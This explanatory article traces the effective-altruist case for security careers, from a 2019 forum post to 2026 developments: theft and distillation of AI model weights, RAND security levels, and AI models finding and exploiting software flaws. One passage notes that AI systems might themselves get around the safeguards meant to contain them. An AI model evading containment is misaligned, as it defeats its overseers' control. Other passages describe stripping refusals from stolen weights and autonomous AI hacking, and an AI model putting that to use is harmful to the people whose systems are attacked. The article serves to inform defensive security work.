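# The early effective-altruist case for information security careers to reduce catastrophic risk

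## What was proposed in 2019, and by whom?

Information security is the work of protecting information and computer systems from people who have no authority to read, alter or destroy them. On 20 June 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, two employees of a philanthropic funder, proposed it as a career for people who want to prevent global catastrophes. Their post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argued that spies and thieves would increasingly target advanced AI and dangerous biological knowledge, that the organisations holding them would struggle to find suitable defenders, and that some readers might become those defenders. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, including through choice of career.

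### Security work and global catastrophe

The US standards agency, NIST, defines information security by three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (authorized users can access it). Zabel and Muehlhauser worried mostly about confidentiality. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original working as before, and its owner may not notice the theft.

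Much information security work is routine. About 192,900 people held jobs as information security analysts in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. They watch networks for break-ins and investigate any they find, maintain firewalls and encryption, look for weaknesses, write security standards and help colleagues with new products. Jarrah Bloomfield, who later reviewed the career for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, separates these defensive jobs from "offensive" ones, in which hackers attack a client's systems with permission so that the client can fix the weaknesses they find. Small organisations mostly need defenders, and often have only one. Besides configuring systems, that person has to keep persuading colleagues to put up with the extra steps that good security requires.

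Bloomfield illustrates the stakes with the 2016 US presidential campaign. That March, John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a forged email warning that someone had his Gmail password. A campaign aide checked the email and replied that it was legitimate, but later said this was a typo for "illegitimate". Podesta or a member of his staff clicked the link, and Russian intelligence hackers got into an account holding about 60,000 emails, some of which they leaked in the last weeks of the race.

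The U.S. Code (2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves the term existential risk for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Its examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and the accidental or deliberate misuse of new technologies. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote only about dangers from AI and biology. When a reader asked in the comments about hackers getting into nuclear weapons, the person who replied said that work on this would presumably be valuable too, but that they knew very little about it.

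### The funder and the careers charity

Zabel and Muehlhauser worked on catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By its own account, it took that name in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. Its staff research causes and recommend grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and says the couple have given more than $4 billion through it (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

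80,000 Hours is a separate charity that publishes career research and advises people one to one, aiming to move talented graduates into work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. In February 2019, four months before the post, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $4,795,803 over two years to 80,000 Hours, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)*. The funder is still the charity's largest donor and has given more than £20 million in total, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*.

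When 80,000 Hours began recommending security careers, it was agreeing with employees of its main funder. The two endorsements therefore count for less than they would from organisations that had reached the same view without contact, though the agreement is not evidence of pressure from the funder.

### How effective altruists compare careers

Both organisations choose what to work on by asking roughly the same questions. How much would the world gain if someone solved the problem (importance, or scale)? How many people and how much money are already at work on it (neglectedness)? How far would more effort get (tractability, or solvability)? Open Philanthropy devised the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a product of three ratios:

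good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The ratios stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle quantities cancel, leaving the good one more person can expect to do. Neglectedness matters because one more person adds proportionally more to a smaller field. An eleventh person adds 10% to the effort of ten, while one more person adds only 0.1% to the effort of a thousand. With everything else equal, the newcomer to the smaller field does a hundred times as much good. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* explains the economic reason by comparing the work to picking fruit from a tree, where the first pickers take what hangs lowest and each later one has to reach further.

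A known weakness of the framework is that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, so anyone can make a problem look more or less urgent by defining it more narrowly or broadly. Information security as a whole is a large, well-paid field that nobody would call neglected, but in 2019 there were only a handful of jobs in security for people working on global catastrophes. Whether that smaller field was neglected depends on whether workers from the larger one could fill those jobs whenever they were needed.

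Personal fit and replaceability also matter when choosing a career. Fit matters because, according to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the job just as well. Zabel and Muehlhauser accounted for this in their original claim that a member of an AI project's security team could do a lot of good if they were better at the job than the person who would otherwise have had it, or understood the dangers of AI better.

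### The argument, step by step

The post contains no scores of the kind 80,000 Hours uses. Its reasoning comes down to eight premises and a conclusion.

1. As AI grows more capable, states and others will mount increasingly sophisticated and well-funded cyberattacks on the leading AI projects in order to steal their technology.
2. Such attacks make a catastrophe more likely. A malicious or careless group could become the first to deploy transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The attacks could also worsen a race between developers that leaves too little time for safety work.
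3. Security experts can help with research on AI risk as well: on making AI systems do what people intend, on automated hacking, and on cryptographic ways for rival AI projects or states to check each other's conduct.
4. People who study how to prevent a man-made pandemic produce information that could help someone cause one. Some states probably run bioweapons programmes, and states are also the likeliest to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.
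5. Ordinary hiring will leave a shortage of security experts who focus on these risks. (Open Philanthropy had been looking for one since February 2018 without success.)
6. People who enter the field because of catastrophic risk will find these jobs more attractive than equally skilled colleagues would, and may do them better.
7. Demand will grow, so that within ten years there will more likely than not be dozens of such jobs.
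8. Someone who trains in security and never gets one of those jobs will still have a lucrative profession.

The conclusion is that people worried about global catastrophes should look further into security careers and, if the case for them holds up, those suited to the work should seriously consider moving into it.

Stolen AI and leaked biological research are separate dangers, and either would give a security expert something worth guarding even if the other never materialized. But the argument depends on the claim about hiring. If AI developers and biosecurity groups could fill their posts by advertising them at the going rate, a newcomer who retrained out of concern for humanity would mostly displace someone equally good, however grave the danger. The growth in demand determines how many people should take the advice, and the option of falling back on ordinary security work limits how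 much they lose if they are wrong.

The authors' evidence was also uneven. They based their claims about AI theft on a common view among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, while noting much disagreement about the details. They relied on public statements and conversations with people in national security as evidence that bioweapons programmes existed. They drew on their own experience only for hiring, and that experience was one search by one unusual employer.

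Zabel and Muehlhauser described themselves as "especially wary of making strong recommendations", and their post carries a notice that it does not represent an official position of Open Philanthropy. They expected the training to be very challenging, but did not know what it would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed, and they had done little research into how to enter the field. They advised switching only for people who could accept the risk of finding no directly relevant job in the next couple of years. They had also studied the path in less depth than 80,000 Hours usually would before publishing a career profile, as was acknowledged in the comments.

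### The job they had in mind

The 2019 proposal was that security experts could build threat models for organisations working on catastrophic risk, identifying who was likely to attack, what those attackers could do, how they might get in and which assets most needed protecting. The experts could then compare the available defences, including rules and habits as well as software, and decide which to prioritise.

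Security experts could also estimate how much risk the defences would remove, so that researchers could decide which lines of work to pursue. This task has no obvious counterpart in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of an analyst's duties. Security staff at an ordinary company protect a business that others have chosen, but here they would have a say in the research agenda, because an organisation that cannot keep a dangerous finding from a capable state may do better not to produce it. The last task was closer to ordinary security work and involved putting the defences in place, maintaining them and auditing them.

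One reader doubted that such people were hard to find. The reader had hired security consultants a couple of times, at rates that might exceed $200 an hour, and had found it no harder than any other hiring. The reader wondered whether the authors wanted people who could invent new cryptography. According to the reply, new cryptography might sometimes help but was not the typical case. The key roles were closer to what the industry sometimes calls a "security officer", someone who would think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including attacks by states on one particular organisation, and design partly custom systems to meet them. Security officers would also ask users how much inconvenience the protection caused, weigh that against the security gained, and train the staff. An outside contractor could handle a task like securing an odd set-up of cloud servers.

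The role Open Philanthropy itself was trying to fill was even more unusual. Most security staff defend one employer, but this hire would have helped both the funder and several of its grantees, whose needs might differ greatly. Open Philanthropy was also looking for help building a field of security experts who cared about catastrophic risk. The vacancy was therefore much more specific than a general call to go into cybersecurity.

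### From a forum post to a priority path

In June 2019, 80,000 Hours had not yet endorsed the proposal. It ran a form where interested readers could leave their details for staff at both organisations to see, and was considering research into how people might enter the field. The post won an EA Forum Prize for that month.

The post's argument was first put to an outside expert on 25 October 2019, on the charity's podcast. *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) lists the post as the episode's "motivating article", and the host, Robert Wiblin, told Schneier that it had prompted the invitation. Schneier is a cryptographer and widely read commentator on computer security who was then based at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center and had recently written *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, on the dangers of connecting everything to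 the internet. He agreed that computer security was a great way to improve the world, since every other technology depends on it, and that protecting an organisation one believes in was a good use of the skill. But his reasons differed from Wiblin's. He was less worried about AI and biological catastrophes than about the insecure devices people already owned, and thought that work on present problems would carry over to future ones.

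In 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, a list that drew on suggestions from six advisers. It included information security as an option that might be as promising for many people as the charity's top recommendations. The charity did not make the field a priority path because it had spent little time investigating how people in it could succeed and do good. The entry cited the 2019 post for the case in favour and Schneier for the doubts about AI and biology.

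Bloomfield's full review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, with contributions from Jeffrey Ladish, who had also commented on the 2019 post before it was published. 80,000 Hours made information security a priority path in April 2023. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives reasons that closely follow the earlier argument: hackers might steal a powerful AI model or instructions for a dangerous virus, poor security might contribute to a technological race, too few altruistic people had entered the field, and people who didn't get the best jobs would still have a marketable skill. The new evidence was a government forecast of fast growth in security jobs and the charity's conversations with people at key organisations, especially AI developers, who often said these roles were very important and hard to fill.

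The tone had changed more than the argument. Zabel and Muehlhauser had asked for further investigation and warned how little they knew. Four years later, 80,000 Hours ranked the career among the highest-impact paths it had researched. By 2026 it had narrowed its advice again, and its *AI security* recommends the work mainly to people who already have security experience or can build it quickly.

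## Why would AI developers need protection from spies and thieves?

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected attacks on AI companies to grow as AI improved. They worried about what a thief might do with the technology and how fear of theft might change developers' behaviour.

### How theft could lead to catastrophe

Few organisations have the money, specialised chips and expertise to build the most advanced AI, so only a few developers could be the first to deploy transformative AI. If those developers are fairly careful, everyone is somewhat safer because careless ones are behind them. A successful theft immediately removes that protection, because the thief gets the finished system without having spent years learning how it behaves. The thief may also want to use it for purposes its developer would reject.

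The 2019 post assumed that the leading developers are more careful than those likely to steal from them. This is easy to accept for a terrorist group, but harder to show for every government that might try. A reader who thinks the leading companies are reckless may even suspect that better security could do harm.

The threat of theft could make AI developers rush even if nobody steals anything. A developer that expects rivals to copy its work has less to gain from waiting, because its lead is smaller than its technical results suggest. Rivals who expect to steal from each other may all conclude that spending time on safety would only help their competitors catch up. According to the post, this could lead to a race in which developers deploy transformative AI before doing enough research on making it behave as intended, or enough testing of how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

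In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser applied this to a developer with a comfortable lead. Even if its leaders did not fear that a rival would overtake them by honest means, they would probably be more willing to pay for extensive safety checks if they were confident that nobody would steal the technology in the meantime.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's leaders estimate a 5% chance each month that someone will steal their finished model. The chance of a theft is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, over three months of testing, and 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, over a year. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 1%, those figures fall to about 3% and 11%. A year of testing is a reasonable choice at an 11% risk, but at 46% the odds are nearly even that someone else will be running the model before the tests are finished.

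The confidence has to be justified, though. Leaders who overestimate their security will take their time and have the model stolen anyway, which may be worse than hurrying. A security team therefore has to reduce the risk of theft and give management an honest estimate of it.

### What a thief gains from model weights

The post referred broadly to "AI-related intellectual property", which could mean code, training methods or research plans. Later discussion has concentrated on model weights, the numbers, set during training, that make up the finished model. Sella Nevo, who led a study of the subject at the research organisation RAND, explained why in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Weights are the end product of all the expensive parts of AI development, namely computing power, data and accumulated training techniques. Nevo cited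 estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, before counting talent and infrastructure. Running a trained model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write).

A thief would still need some machine-learning expertise and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights do not always reveal. Nevo considered these obstacles small compared with training a model from scratch. The low price per token is a little misleading, since a state would need a great many chips to run thousands of copies at once. But it would also need those chips to run a model of its own, in addition to the ones it used for training.

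Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Some are in separate software that monitors customers' requests and blocks dangerous ones, and a thief running the weights on private computers doesn't have to use it. Others come from training the model to refuse such requests. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a thief can keep training the model and "train that right out".

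Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary. Fable, the public product, has broader filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos lacks some of them, which makes it better suited to hacking, and is available only to invited organisations. Anyone who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have those of Mythos.

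An AI developer's most dangerous models may be ones it never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, lists several kinds kept for internal use, including versions without trained-in refusals, versions deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and versions fine-tuned to test how much harm a model could do. Many are altered copies of public products. A thief who stole a version without refusals would not have to train them away. The essay argues that any internal model riskier than the company's leading public one needs stronger protection than the public one gets.

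In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Nevo said that whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation comes out depends on what the thief wants. For a country seeking economic advantage, the model would become less valuable as it aged, though the theft might still put the country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But if someone wants to do something terrible and the stolen model is good enough to help, the release of a better model a few months later makes no difference.

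### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

The obvious objection is that trying to protect AI developers from state spies is hopeless. The best intelligence agencies have broken into better-protected organisations than AI start-ups, and a company cannot outspend a government. If a state can always get in, an extra security expert would help very little.

Wiblin put a version of this to Schneier in the 2019 podcast episode. Schneier conceded that attack is easier than defence, and that if the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to be in your computer, it would be. But he denied that this made defence pointless, because security is always relative to a particular attacker. A government has a budget and a list of priorities. If Amnesty International's defences cost more to break than the Chinese government is willing to spend on Amnesty, they hold. Even modest defences may delay an attack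 on a minor target by several years.

This is more reassuring for Amnesty than for an AI developer, which may be near the top of the list. When Wiblin raised that case, Schneier gave the example of Google, which had greatly improved its defences after both Chinese hackers and the NSA penetrated it. He thought Google was probably secure against most attacks by states, but acknowledged that outsiders did not know the details. Google is one of the richest companies in the world and had been working on the problem for years, so its success is weak evidence of what a young AI company could manage.

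Schneier was much less hopeful about keeping AI secret for long. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he told Wiblin that companies tended to publish their algorithms and keep back their training data and finished models, but "those aren't secrets for long". He said companies should assume that their models would get out and rely on moving fast for security, since the state of the art would be out of date six months later.

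This is sensible advice for an ordinary business, but in AI it could add to the risk of catastrophe. A developer that protects itself by always having a newer model has a reason to shorten its safety checks, which is the kind of haste the 2019 post warned about. A newer model also doesn't stop anyone from misusing the old one.

Karnofsky agreed that keeping a model from a state was very hard, but he thought security could still delay a theft. In an exchange that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Wiblin suggested that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. Karnofsky replied that attackers often fail at very difficult things. They might botch several attempts, and the delay could give the developer time to build something better, since with very powerful systems "you could do a lot in a few months".

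He also distinguished stealing a model from stealing it undetected. If governments one day monitor AI development and punish theft, a state that can't hide a break-in may decide against attempting one. Defences that fail to stop intruders can therefore still deter them, if the defences detect break-ins and somebody is willing to act on them. This is the most speculative part of his reply for now, because no such system of punishment exists.

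Wiblin's concession about a billion dollars matters less than it seems to, because by Nevo's figures that sum would have paid for training GPT-4 more than twelve times over. A state with enough chips and expertise would do better to train its own model than to spend that much stealing one. The price would be worth paying only for a state that lacked the chips or the knowledge, or for a model far more expensive to produce. Security can make theft a bad investment without making it impossible, but the cost of training has risen quickly, and so has the value of a stolen model.

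Nova DasSarma, a security engineer then at Anthropic, described some of the attacks that defenders face on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One state had found a way to break into iPhones without the owner making any mistake. The attackers sent a file in an obscure image format and used the phone's decompression software to build a small working computer out of logical operations, which then delivered the rest of the attack. Simpler methods work more often. An attacker might befriend an employee at a party, get into the building and plug in a USB stick. The employee doesn't have to be important, because anyone who connects to the office wifi can provide a way in.

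DasSarma advised developers to leave less to steal and to notice intruders sooner. Developers save many copies of a model during training. They can encrypt the copies they no longer use and move them to storage that takes hours to read from, with an alarm that goes off if anyone tries. This could delay an intruder by the hours or days that defenders need, though it would not make a company impregnable.

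Those who find such measures inadequate have sometimes suggested that companies should not train dangerous models until they can protect them. Karnofsky objected that this works only if everyone agrees to it indefinitely. Anthropic has tried a partial version, a policy that ties the training of more capable models to stronger security. Wiblin asked Nick Joseph, who worked on the policy, what would happen if the required security proved unattainable and competitors carried on anyway. Joseph replied that the company would never demand zero risk, and hoped that by then the danger would be plain enough to justify a pause. His hope depends on how other people react, which a careful company has little control over.

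Another suggestion was to move the whole effort inside the NSA or whichever organisation has the best security. Karnofsky thought that a company with enough good security staff could learn to do whatever the NSA did. Government networks are also less safe than the suggestion implies. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool, Artex, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters, whose story ran in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report. China has consistently denied such accusations.

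### How well protected are the leading companies?

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, have given this debate a common scale. They classify a developer's defences by the most capable attacker they can keep from the model weights. SL1 is enough to stop amateurs. According to the definitions quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a system at SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions.

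These definitions reflect Schneier's point about priorities. An intelligence agency might fail against an SL4 company in its ordinary work but succeed once its government made that company a priority, and even SL5 does not guarantee protection.

Early outside judgments of the companies were harsh. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) described the security at some top laboratories as "pitiful", based on work by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, later gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, though he thought the problem could be solved with enough work.

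By 2026 the usual estimate put the leading AI companies' security at around SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave roughly the same level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, and Reuters could not confirm the report. Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that the company says little in public about its defences to avoid helping attackers, according to a later version of the story, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

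The complaint about precision is fair, since an outside assessor could easily miss a protection that the company keeps quiet about or a hole that it doesn't know of. But on the question that matters most here, Anthropic's own account supports the assessment. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers armed with chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no leading developer could meet the standard of protecting against such attackers and that it was investing heavily to get there.

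Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that protection against China would require much more than SL3. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should make them do it. Both were describing a lack of effort as well as a lack of known solutions, which gives some reason to hope that more security staff would help.

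There has been some progress towards SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems and limits how quickly data can leave its network, although it enforces this limit in network software, while SL4 calls for hardware. Such a limit is especially useful for protecting model weights, because the files are so large that a thief would have to stay hidden for much longer to copy a whole model. AI companies have also begun to hire from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

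The attackers are improving as well. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found the same method in every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, partly because anyone can now download software that automates the steps of an attack. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

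RAND defines its levels by the attackers a company can stop, so a company that changes nothing will fall to a lower level as those attackers improve. These improvements are also blurring the distinction between criminals and states, on which the levels depend. Zabel and Muehlhauser had expected automated hacking to matter mostly as a subject for research, but it now directly affects how hard the job they recommended will be.

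### What thieves have taken so far

The forecast that valuable AI would attract spies has held up well. The security company CrowdStrike judged in June 2026 that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to The Jerusalem Post. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, told the Financial Times that spies now target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries, Constantin reports. Both companies profit from alarm about espionage, but US officials have made similar accusations.

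In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while developing business ties in China. The material would have helped someone build the computing systems used to train large models, but it did not include a leading model's weights. Because Ding was an employee with legitimate access, stronger defences against outside hackers would not have been enough to prevent the theft.

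Several other incidents have become public:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- In March 2026 a wrongly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most closely guarded model, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.
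- In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
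- In September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, used Claude to break into ChatGPT, as Rao reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

These incidents are embarrassing, but they look little like the sophisticated state attacks forecast in 2019. Two were mistakes, one was the work of contractors, and another was part of an authorised search for flaws. They are better evidence of weak basic security at the companies than of successful attacks by foreign intelligence services. However, the attacks that become public are likely to be the clumsier ones.

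As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The closest well-known case is from March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA online. Meta had been giving the weights to approved researchers, so no one needed to break into the company to get them.

The absence of a known theft of model weights is somewhat reassuring, since a government that had a leading American model for long enough would probably find uses for it that outsiders could notice. But a company may not notice that someone has copied its model, and both thief and victim have reasons to keep quiet. The lack of a known case is therefore also consistent with a competent agency having taken the weights, and with defences at about SL3, it would be rash to assume that companies have kept them safe.

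### Copying a model without breaking in

Chinese companies have meanwhile been getting much of what a thief would want through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Distillation is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model, but the leading American developers forbid competitors to use it on their products.

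In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models. The agencies say that the firms have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and say it has significantly reduced the time and money the firms need to train a leading model.

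The methods resembled fraud more than burglary. The firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They reached the models through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide the origin of requests, and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. They also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training a new model than answers alone. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

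Some of the details are less convincing. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 was released at the beginning of that year. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies have grouped later versions with the originals. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful about claims of how much any one Chinese model drew on any one American model.

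Perfect protection of the weights would have stopped none of this, which is a problem for the 2019 argument. A company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers, and a competitor with enough of those answers can copy a good part of what the model can do. The effect on a race is similar to that of theft. If a rival can close much of the gap soon after each release, the leader has less time for safety.

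Security staff can still do something about distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts with far heavier use than an ordinary subscriber's, sharing information between companies to recognise campaigns spread across several of them, and subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers. This is more like detecting credit-card fraud than keeping spies out of a server room, and the 2019 post did not mention this kind of work.

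Openly released weights are a more basic difficulty. Some developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' weights, so abilities that a Chinese firm has distilled from a closed American model may soon be available to everybody. The commentary at rud.is complains that Mythos 5 remains restricted while GLM 5.3, an open model that its author considers equally capable, is freely available. Others would dispute that comparison. But Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* argues that open models only have to be good enough for the harm in question, even if the best closed models are better. Where they already are, it argues, restricting a better model will not prevent the harm, and governments would do better to prepare for its effects.

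Securing model weights can now protect only the gap between the best closed models and those that anyone can get by downloading or distilling. That gap matters if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the closed models and defenders can use the time before others catch up. This is much less protection than Zabel and Muehlhauser seemed to promise, since they wrote as though a developer that kept thieves out would keep its technology to itself.

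Their footnote has held up better than the rest. While a company is testing a model before release, outsiders cannot send it questions, so they cannot distil it, and nobody has published its weights. Rivals may still match the model through their own research, but to get that particular model during those weeks or months, they have to steal it or find an insider who will. The company also knows least about what the model can do during this period, and a few more months without a theft would be most useful then.

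## What else could security experts do about AI risk?

In their 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that security experts could help with research on automated hacking and on cryptography for rivals who don't trust each other, as well as guard AI companies. They added that some researchers thought a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, was important for research on making AI do what people intend. Reviews from 2026, such as the one by 80,000 Hours, add that AI systems might themselves get around the safeguards meant to contain them, a danger the 2019 post did not discuss.

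### A forecast about automated hacking

According to the post, some researchers believed that automating cyberattack and cyberdefence was one of the most likely ways for AI to transform the world before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no argument for this view and did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They hoped that people who understood both security and catastrophic risk would find out.

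Schneier offered a more definite forecast four months later, in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He told Wiblin that software is full of flaws because nobody knows how to write it securely, and that machines seemed well suited to finding them. Attackers and defenders would both use machines for this, but attackers could exploit a flaw only until someone fixed it, and the fix would be permanent. Schneier thought software flaws could disappear in "5, 10, 20 years" if programmers' tools automatically checked all new code.

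First, though, there would be a "very bad intermediate time" in which machines found the flaws in all the software already in use. Schneier expected defenders to cope partly by monitoring networks for attempts to exploit known but unfixed flaws. He was especially worried about cheap devices. Apple, Google and Microsoft pay engineers to write and send out fixes, but the maker of an internet-connected toaster often has no such team, and the toaster may be in use for 15 years. Cars can last for 40 years, and nobody knows how to secure consumer software that old.

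### What the machines had found by 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives several examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

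*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) by the next morning.

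Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. But Opus 4.6 was bad at exploiting flaws. When Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

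Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to the project's 12 launch partners, which included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair the most important systems before others had similar models.

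According to 80,000 Hours, they had only eight weeks before Anthropic released a public version, Fable, and within days of the release the US government forced the company to disable it on national security grounds. Fable has since returned to general sale. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models with looser filters.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic paid human experts to check the worst findings before reporting them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. The company allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, more than twice the eight weeks before Fable came out.

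Firefox shows how much a well-staffed project can do. Its developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An attacker usually has to get through more than one of Firefox's layers of defence, so even a high-severity flaw may not be enough on its own to take over a computer.

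Mozilla also credits its own improved methods for directing AI models, developed with Opus 4.6 before it received Mythos Preview. Its older defences helped too. The models repeatedly tried one way of breaking out of the browser's protected area and failed, because Mozilla had already changed the design to block it.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Mozilla now intends to have AI check each change to Firefox as programmers make it, which is very close to the good outcome Schneier described. But few open-source projects can call on 100 people, and no one is there to fix the toaster's software. Firefox may get through the bad period fairly soon, but much other software has only just entered it.

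Like Schneier, Carlini and colleagues think that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies are careless about releases, but that defenders will gain in the long term. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers have become a standard tool of defence. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because Mythos Preview can also work out how to exploit a crash, which a fuzzer leaves to the attacker.

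### Flaws in the mathematics
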